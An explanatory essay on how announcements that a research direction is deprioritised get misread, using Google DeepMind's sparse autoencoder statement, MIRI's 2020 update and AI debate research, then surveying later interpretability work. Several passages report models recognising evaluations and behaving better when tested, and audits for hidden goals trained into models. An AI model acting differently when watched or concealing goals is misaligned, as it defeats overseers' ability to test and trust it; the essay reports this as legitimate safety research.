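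Garriga-Alonso's summary is more surprising, because he likes SAEs and was complaining about people who dismiss them. He reports that people now tell him SAEs don't work, implying that he should work on something else, and he calls this "an overcorrection". Yet in shortening the team's statement, he also made it sound too final. The team had kept SAEs as a tool, and probes were not among the three new directions it named. His mistake is easy to understand, because the team had praised probes as monitors that need little compute, and half of the authors later worked on probes.

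The "boo" and "yay" comment was a joke, and its author went on to reconcile the two teams' results. SAEs may find parts that the model really computes with, which would explain Anthropic's success in tracing a model's reasoning. If those parts don't match human concepts very well, probes built from them could still fail on unfamiliar data. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it takes much longer to explain than the one-line joke.

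### MIRI's 2020 update

MIRI had a similar experience with research that it kept mostly private. In 2017 it began several lines of work that it called its "new research directions". It mainly hoped to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the kind of machine learning behind today's models.

In its year-end update, MIRI (2020) quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, who wrote that the project had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer [Yudkowsky] nor I have sufficient hope" to keep focusing mainly on it. Soares did not know whether the fault lay with MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow for a field that he thought faced a deadline. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the work. Others moved to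 new experiments or left.

MIRI was also running other research programmes. The same update presented new work on agent foundations, such as infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

A forum user described MIRI as "giving up on their current approach to agent foundations". A MIRI employee replied that this work was continuing and that MIRI's update was about scaling back the directions begun in 2017. The user then explained that they had meant "agent foundations" broadly, as any attempt to understand agency at a basic level. MIRI used the term for a particular set of problems. The user had a point under the broader meaning, since MIRI was leaving the approach it had once found most promising.

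MIRI's choice of name made this misunderstanding more likely. "New research directions" didn't describe the research, so anyone passing on the news had to substitute something more informative. Outsiders knew MIRI for agent foundations, so they were likely to substitute that. They had never seen the abandoned work, so they couldn't check whether the description fit. MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team in 2024, in a separate decision, so a student who had believed the mistaken version of the 2020 news would have written the team off four years too early.

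### How the conditions disappear

A title can leave out limits that the announcement itself states. The main part of the title that Nanda and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's post ends with "Deprioritising SAE Research", and the qualifiers "fundamental" and "for the moment" first appear in the summary below it. Someone who repeated the title accurately would therefore have made a broader claim than the team did. Kantamneni and colleagues chose a safer title for their probing study by phrasing it as a question, "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?"

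Writers can also easily drop the conditions from an announcement because the sentence is still grammatical without them. "We are deprioritising SAE research" is shorter and more interesting than the full version. The name of the method is harder to drop, although a writer can replace it with a broader term, as in the newsletter.

Readers can then rely on a company's prestige instead of the evidence. Eight people signed the statement, and they disagreed about how much weight the main experiment deserved, but the newsletter presented it as an announcement by Google DeepMind. The next sentence of the essay describes the optimism of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. A reader who stops there learns that two famous companies disagree, but not how SAEs performed.

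SAEs had also benefited from prestige. In early 2025, after some papers critical of SAEs, a forum user guessed that the bad news was overblown, reasoning that SAEs made up half of mechanistic interpretability and that so many talented people were unlikely to be wrong. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's early popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and to the number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring. People who took up SAEs for such reasons have little basis for disputing an announcement from Nanda.

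A more careful reader can make a different mistake by lowering their opinion of SAEs because of the announcement, then lowering it again after reading the papers behind it. This counts the same evidence twice, because Smith and colleagues based their judgement on their own experiment and three other projects.

The earlier Bayesian example shows how much this matters. Four independent failures, each multiplying the odds by 2/3, lowered the probability that SAEs were transformative from 0.50 to 0.16. Suppose that the team had reasoned in exactly this way and announced the answer. A reader who treats the announcement as new evidence of the same strength as all four tests, and then adds the tests, gets odds of

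$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.04$$

which is a probability of about 4 per cent. The second multiplication has no new experiment behind it.

The announcement deserves some weight of its own because it also reflects the team's unpublished experience. If that experience counts as one more failed test, the right multiplier is $(2/3)^5$, and the probability is about 12 per cent. Readers have to estimate what the team knew beyond the papers, which is difficult unless the team says how much of its judgement came from unpublished experience.

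Nanda tried to do this in the exchange that Marks copied below the statement. He acknowledged that the team's own experiment was the "more emotionally salient" part, which gives readers another reason to overrate it.

Two people contributed to both the statement and the probing study, so a reader who counts the researchers behind each will count those two twice. Retellings can be double counted too. For example, the essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott contains no new test of SAEs, so its paragraph on SAEs should not change the view of a reader who already knows the statement.

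### Zollman's model of giving up too soon

If a community abandons a good method by mistake, it may stop producing the evidence that would reveal the mistake. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with a model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains and re-examines that model.

Ten doctors have been using an old drug that works exactly half the time. A new drug works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time, and they don't know which. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is the better one. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug looks better, then updates on those results and on the results of the colleagues they are in contact with. If the new drug succeeds $s$ times in $n$ uses, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is better by

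$$\left(\frac{0.501}{0.499}\right)^{2s-n}$$

Suppose the new drug is better, but one doctor gets only 480 successes in 1,000. A run this bad happens about one time in ten. It multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by 0.85, which pushes any doctor whose belief was between 50 and 54 per cent below one half. Those doctors return to the old drug. Since they already know how well it works, they learn nothing about the new one from their later results. If all ten go back, they get no more evidence about the new drug and never discover their mistake.

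How many doctors give up depends on how many hear about the bad run. If everyone talks to everyone else, all ten hear about it at once. If the doctors form a ring and each talks only to two neighbours, seven don't hear about it, and some of them will probably keep using the new drug long enough to show that it works. In Zollman's simulations, communities with fewer connections learned more slowly but were more likely to end up with the better option. Stubborn doctors, who start with strong beliefs, can protect a community in the same way. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree.

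A widely read announcement resembles Zollman's fully connected network, because everyone hears the same bad news at the same time. Unlike people in an information cascade, the doctors in Zollman's model share their results completely and honestly, yet they can still reach the wrong conclusion.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with up to 100 researchers and success rates of up to 70 per cent for the better option. They found that fewer connections between researchers helped only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and options that were almost equally good. Otherwise, fewer connections slowed the researchers down.

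If the true success rate is 50.1 per cent, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 point the wrong way. If the doctors are instead deciding between 55 and 45 per cent, and the true rate is 55 per cent, fewer than one batch in a thousand points the wrong way.

Google DeepMind's statement made two kinds of claim. The first was that the SAEs of early 2025 clearly lost to linear probes on the team's task. Other groups found similar results on other data, and there is little danger in spreading that finding widely. The second was about whether better SAEs would be worth years of work, which is much harder to learn because each attempt takes months and gives ambiguous results. The summary "SAEs don't work" merges the two claims, though it is the second that could lead a community to give up too soon.

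Zollman illustrated the model with stomach ulcers. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria might cause them, with excess acid as the main rival explanation. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his staining method was poor at revealing the relevant bacteria. On the usual account, the study was so influential that researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis for about 30 years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause. The field went wrong even though every researcher had responded sensibly to a large, seemingly careful study.

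The example has not held up well. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis, for several reasons. Reducing acid seemed to help patients, and in the 1940s surgeons began treating ulcers quite successfully by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. The best-known bacterial theory blamed infections in the mouth and tonsils, and other researchers could not reproduce its results. Many doctors had also come to see ulcers as the product of several causes, including stress, rather than of acid or bacteria alone.

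Radomski and colleagues conclude that the episode doesn't illustrate the harm of spreading results too widely, and they suspect that other historical examples would be hard to find. Zollman's model still describes something that could happen, but the best evidence that it does happen no longer holds.

The history of ulcer research also suggests how people may come to misremember the SAE announcement. People can easily treat a large, clear, well-known negative report as the turning point, even if the decline began earlier. Garriga-Alonso calls the Google DeepMind statement the apparent "inflection point" for SAEs, but he also describes earlier setbacks, such as Lee Sharkey's group leaving SAEs for a method that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations.

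### The opposite risk

A team can add qualifications so that its announcement isn't read as a final verdict, but if it adds too many, everybody can find a reason to carry on as before and the announcement saves no effort. Smith and colleagues, for example, wrote that "future SAE work is valuable" and that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs. An enthusiast could quote both remarks accurately and ignore the rest.

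Excessive caution in an announcement can waste research time. In the earlier calculation, if the method has a 90 per cent chance of being a dead end and ten groups drop it, the announcement saves 41 person-months on average. If hedging persuades eight of those groups to continue, the saving falls to about 7 person-months.

A team that worries about overclaiming can often do more by narrowing a claim than by softening it. "SAEs may still be useful in some situations" is a hedge. It is almost certainly true, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether to start a particular project. "We expect probes to beat SAEs wherever there are good labels for the concept" is a limit. It gives researchers a reason to stop only if they have such labels. It is also a bolder claim, because a single good SAE result on labelled data would count against it.

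### Features that help

The most useful precaution is to publish the finding separately from the decision. Smith and colleagues put both in one post, and the title joined them with "and". Two linked posts with separate titles would have let people cite the experiment without announcing a verdict on the method. It would also have been clearer that the experiment was only one reason for the decision.

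People retelling an announcement are more likely to keep dates than phrases like "for the moment". Both versions of the essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott kept the month of the statement but dropped that phrase. An end date would have been part of the news. Someone who reads in 2027 that a team stopped designing SAEs "until the end of 2025" knows that the information is out of date, but "for the moment" gives the reader no date to check.

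If a group says what would make it return to the work, other groups can watch for that condition, but only if they can tell when somebody has met it. The conditions Smith and colleagues gave were too loose for that, and MIRI gave other groups even less to go on in 2020. MIRI hoped to rescue the work by finding out what had gone wrong, but outsiders could not have recognised success.

Releasing the tools lets others keep producing evidence after the team has left, which addresses the central danger in Zollman's model. Gemma Scope was already public when Google DeepMind cut back, so anyone who doubted the team's judgement could test it. The team also released unfinished ideas, including its penalty for latents that are active too often. MIRI had kept its abandoned research private, so outsiders could not help determine which of Soares's three explanations for the failure was right.

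A well-scoped version of the 2025 decision might have read: "We will not design new kinds of SAE before the end of 2025, but we will keep using the ones we have. We will reconsider if a probe on 20 latents comes within 0.01 AUROC of an ordinary probe on our out-of-distribution test. We are releasing the public part of that test." Even a careless summary, such as "DeepMind stops designing SAEs until 2026", would be roughly correct. The figures are invented, and a real team might reasonably hesitate to commit to a single number, since somebody could meet the condition with a trick that doesn't generalise. The team could still say that meeting the condition would trigger a review.

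### A precisely stated obstacle

The best guide for future work is an exact account of what blocked the old work. Research on AI safety via debate is an example. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question that is too hard for a human judge to settle directly. They break the dispute into smaller claims, pick one to argue about, and repeat until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. Researchers hope that a system that lies about the original question will eventually have to defend an obvious falsehood.

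*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests with human debaters and judges, many of them about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano had found and fixed several ways to cheat. For example, dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made, which did not know how the argument had gone since.

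They could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong but neither can find the error in. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller primes that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller prime factors, and supports this by picking some number $X$ and claiming that there are none below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two supporting claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

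Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, because the argument looks so unlike an honest one. In their physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw. A judge who checks a step at random will find nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, because the dishonest side can always insist there is a mistake in it somewhere.

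Barnes and Christiano also wrote that, to get past the obstacle, researchers would need to find either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws or a way to trust what models have learned without checking it through debate. They thought theory or machine learning experiments would be better than more tests with people for investigating the second option. Their update was more a negative result than a deprioritization announcement, because it contained no decision about staff or funding. But a team that does cut back can also describe what would get past its obstacle.

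Five years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) took up the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version of debate, the prover, Alice, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she can't find a claim on which he is wrong, Bob wins.

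This makes a hidden flaw count against the person who hid it. In the factoring example, Bob could give both of Alice's claims a middling probability. Alice can't show that either probability is wrong without factoring the number herself, so her argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does.

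Their protocol works for honest provers only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by slightly doubting many of its steps. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to keep out false ones. Stable arguments are a restricted class, roughly of the kind Barnes and Christiano had asked for.

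Stating the problem exactly also made it possible to find mistakes in the solution. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the six authors found and repaired the error. One forum commenter admired the work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and found "avoiding" in the title a bit misleading. The corrected version of July 2026 still has that title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem, so headlines can drop the qualifications from good news too.

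The people who returned to the obstacle already knew it well. Geoffrey Irving had helped to invent debate, had raised the general problem years before 2020, and had commented on drafts of the 2020 update. So the example doesn't show that a stranger would have taken up the problem from the description alone.

SAE researchers may not be able to state their obstacle as exactly as people who prove theorems. The most exact obstacle in Google DeepMind's statement is the performance lost by probing an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Someone designing a new SAE can try to reduce that loss and can tell whether they have succeeded, whether or not they agree with the team's decision to deprioritize SAEs.

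## What later work on sparse autoencoders shows about the announcement

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues made three forecasts that later work can test. They thought SAEs and related methods were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon". They expected SAEs to stay useful in some situations, especially for exploring puzzling failures in models. They also thought some of the flaws might be fixable, but declined to say which.

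Pessimism about a method can be partly self-fulfilling, because the method improves more slowly if people stop working on it. This is a small worry for SAEs. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimated that dozens of people were still working on them in 2025, and Anthropic continued to use them to audit its models.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Lindsey's team there therefore tried to suppress this recognition, known as evaluation awareness. They built a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8 per cent.

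Google DeepMind noted in its December 2025 strategy document that SAEs did not beat this method. The team added that in 2024 it would have been sure that SAEs would help with this kind of steering. So people who knew SAEs well would have wrongly expected them to do better on a problem that affected the release of a real model.

This is only one comparison. The vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, which would make the model act worse for a reason unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind didn't think this had happened. If it had, a cleaner direction from an SAE could have looked less effective because it didn't affect those concepts.

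Other results on concepts that researchers choose in advance are more mixed than they were in March 2025. Google DeepMind mentioned a study in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, though not on English-only data. Jørgensen and Hansen state in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" at steering. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, argues that such successes need not contradict the earlier failures, because the studies differ in the tokens read, the method of choosing latents and the baseline. It recommends holding the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed while varying the rest.

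At best, these results show that SAEs are competitive with ordinary methods on some tasks, far short of what people hoped for in 2024. The forecast that SAEs would not soon transform interpretability has held. Nanda had moved away from SAEs early. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called simple, boring and effective.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

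There is no list of a model's real concepts to check an SAE against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the right number of latents and the right number active at once, and counted how many of the 3,200 directions the latents matched.

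When every direction was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the 3,200 directions. One of them closely matched only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 99.9 per cent of the directions.

In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK found 43 per cent of the directions, and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent.

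An SAE can explain so much with so few correct latents because some directions appear much more often than others. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of directions account for about 59 per cent of all appearances. An SAE that learns these and roughly approximates the rest will get a good score. But safety work needs the rare directions. A concept such as sabotage is presumably rare in ordinary text, so the SAE would miss it.

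The artificial data may be harder than real activations. About 20 directions are active in its 100 dimensions, whereas in the real model that Korznikov and colleagues studied next, a typical SAE used 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. Nobody knows how many concepts are active in the real model, but if the SAE's figure is roughly right, real activations are only about a third as crowded.

For that second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three versions in which they kept some part at or near its random starting values. In the first, the latents' directions don't change at all. In the second, the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder is random, so training can adjust how strongly a text must match a latent's pattern before the latent activates, but can't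 change the pattern.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with a random part |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variation explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If these tests measured how well an SAE had learned the model's concepts, the fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful concepts, which is a weaker claim than saying SAEs have found none.

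The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the random component will barely overlap with any particular concept, so the learned component may account for most of the direction's overlap with a concept. When only the directions are fixed, the SAE can still learn which texts should activate each latent, which is what the interpretability score measures.

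The gaps may be small but real. Chanin measured how much such scores vary when researchers repeat the same test on the same SAE, using the same layer of the same model. Two automated interpretability scores had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable, so a gap of 0.03 probably means training helped a little. The probing gap of 0.03 would be reliable for probes that use five latents but not for probes that use one.

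### Which flaws turned out to be fixable

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a new collection of SAEs that applied several lessons from March. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the collection covers base and chat versions of five model sizes, and some of its SAEs have up to a million latents. The team fine-tuned a version of every SAE for the chat models, having found in March that SAEs trained without real chat data did worse. It also added a penalty to stop latents from being active too often and used the Matryoshka method to reduce absorption.

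The release partly answers Tom McGrath's question about what counted as "fundamental" research. Google DeepMind evidently thought it could train hundreds of SAEs for other people while deprioritising research on how to improve them. The release is not evidence, however, that the new SAEs are better at anything.

Such evidence is hard to get. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and found that two of its measures of overall quality should not be used. With some settings, their scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, changing only the random starting point. On nine of the measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds, so a researcher who ran only one round would have reported a winner that was mostly luck.

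The most reliable measure used the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, and even it separated similar SAEs poorly. Earlier claims that a new design was slightly better may therefore have been wrong, and researchers may also have missed real improvements. Smith and colleagues had found it extremely hard to tell fixable flaws from fundamental ones. It now appears that this was partly because the field's measures are too noisy to show when a flaw has been fixed.

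The Matryoshka design, for example, was found to reduce absorption, a known defect, and no later result overturns that finding. But the reduction did not bring its dictionary much closer to the true directions in the artificial data. It was one of the three designs that found only 7 to 9 per cent of them. It found slightly more of the moderately common directions than the others did and missed some of the most common ones.

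*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports another defect, which average scores hide. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents that contributed most to the activations tended to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activity on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30 per cent. In SAEs for the small model GPT-2, forcing fewer latents to be active was associated with more of this concentration in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. If sparsity causes the problem, the problem will be difficult to fix, because sparsity is supposed to make SAEs interpretable.

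Researchers have had more success improving how people use SAEs than improving the SAEs themselves. For steering, they can choose a latent by its effect on the output instead of its description. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer well. Work on root causes also continues. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from November, attributes some of the trouble to a few extremely large activations and tests a "bypass" design against standard SAEs. Smith and colleagues recommended this kind of project. It is still unclear whether the deepest flaws can be fixed.

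### Finding what nobody specified

By December 2025, Google DeepMind valued SAEs mainly for discovery, and *Position* gives a general argument for that use. SAEs had done well on tasks where the concept is the output, but had lost on tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as detecting names of basketball players.

For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people engage with a news headline. An SAE trained on headlines supplies a list of candidate concepts, such as protest, climate change or "how to" questions, and the researcher checks which of them go with higher engagement. A linear probe could not supply such a list. The concept can already be known to science, as long as the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand.

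*Position* also attributes the losses to the SAE's reconstruction, which contains strictly less information than the original activation and so gives a probe less to work with. This can't be the whole explanation, because discarding information could also help a probe by leaving it fewer coincidences to learn, as Google DeepMind's team had hoped.

Discoveries made with SAEs also need to be compared with what simpler methods can find. In one well-known exercise, researchers used SAEs and other tools to uncover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Google DeepMind counted this in favour of SAEs but noted that the researchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a fancy text search. The DeepMind team doubted that this would work on a real case.

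Anthropic has provided the best evidence that people use SAEs for exploration. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors in our models". Anthropic's researchers typically find a transcript in which a model does something worrying, look for the important latents active in it, then use these as probes on other transcripts or trace how they led to the behaviour. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they used contrasting prompts to pick out relevant groups of latents.

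The same update describes two practical problems. An SAE produces a separate list of active latents for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands of latent activations. Many latents are also boring because they track syntax or the exact words used.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. If 100 latents are active at a time, a 500-token answer gives 50,000 latent activations with an ordinary SAE and 100 with this one. In one of their examples, a chatbot says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95, but the correct answer is 88. The ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

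The researchers then had a language model judge the two kinds of SAE. Given a list of active latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 95 per cent of the time with ordinary latents and 74 per cent with turn-averaged ones. Ordinary latents often reflect particular phrases, which makes a turn easy to identify. But the judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of the turn 77 per cent of the time.

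The update compares two kinds of SAE. Smith and colleagues would presumably have asked how both compare with a language model that reads the transcript, since a wrong answer to a number puzzle is visible in the text. Anthropic's endorsement deserves some weight because it comes from experienced users, but it isn't a controlled test. The forecast that SAEs would stay useful for exploration has held in the sense that skilled people still choose them for it, though it is less clear how much they add to simpler methods.

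### Descriptions in place of latents

Anthropic introduced a competing method for this exploratory work in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method starts with two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learns to turn that text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation, so the text has to carry information about it.

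Like an SAE, this natural language autoencoder (NLA) converts an activation into a readable form and then tries to reconstruct the activation from it. The NLA's readable form is a passage of English, while an SAE's is a list of latents that somebody must interpret. Before working on this alternative, Kantamneni helped lead the largest study of SAE probing, which documented weaknesses of SAEs.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Earlier tools had helped auditors mainly by leading them to the training data responsible, so the auditor in this test had no access to that data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs appear to have been among those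 tools. The model was a toy case and most attempts failed either way, but SAEs were supposed to be good at this kind of task.

NLAs also revealed signs of unstated evaluation awareness. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA texts suggested awareness of being tested 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned it. On real conversations the figure was below 1 per cent. Researchers had to think of evaluation awareness before they could build a steering vector against it in Sonnet 4.5, whereas an NLA can reveal it without anyone looking for it.

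However, NLA training also rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations, and the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues show how much the two can differ. NLAs sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and try to confirm findings by other methods. NLAs also need a lot of computation because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe, which makes it impractical to run them on every token of a long transcript. An SAE needs far less computation per token, which may be one reason Anthropic was still recommending SAEs a month later.

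NLAs support the team's low expectations of SAEs but not a wider pessimism about unsupervised methods. Smith and colleagues had distinguished the two, and still considered interpreting the concepts in activations "a crucial problem". A student who read the statement as a reason to abandon that problem would have missed NLAs, one of the more promising developments of the following year.

### Neurons as a free alternative

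Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons, which requires no second network. Cammarata traces the apparent superposition in the image model InceptionV1 to ordinary causes, such as flaws in the architecture. With improved architectures of the same size, trained on the same data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations on each input raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions on any given input depend mostly on a small share of its neurons. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage, though the comparison was with random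 text, which is fairly easy to rule out. McGrath, who had defended unsupervised learning in the argument over the 2025 statement, is a co-author.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (23 November 2026), Shone and Dunlap reported that individual neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, much as SAEs had. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. If these results hold up, an SAE will have to outperform the model's own neurons to be worth training, and most of the evidence for SAEs has not included that comparison.

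### Whether SAEs were finished

Researchers kept developing and using SAEs in the 20 months after the March 2025 statement, which some readers had taken to mean that SAEs were finished. Google DeepMind itself released a much larger collection of them, Anthropic used them in audits of its most capable models, and researchers were still proposing ways to fix them in November 2026.

Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 gives reasons for the team's shift towards near-term safety work, such as models' unwritten reasoning and the need to investigate real incidents. These reasons concern the urgency of that work, so the update is not a second negative judgement of SAEs. SAEs could serve the new aims as well as the old one.

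Competition from other methods is a more serious threat to SAEs. NLAs need no one to interpret latents, neurons need no training, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out a model's intermediate concepts with one linear map per layer. All three can be used for the exploratory work that Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain useful for. If SAEs fall out of use, it may be because a better method replaced them in that work, a possibility the 2025 experiments did not test.
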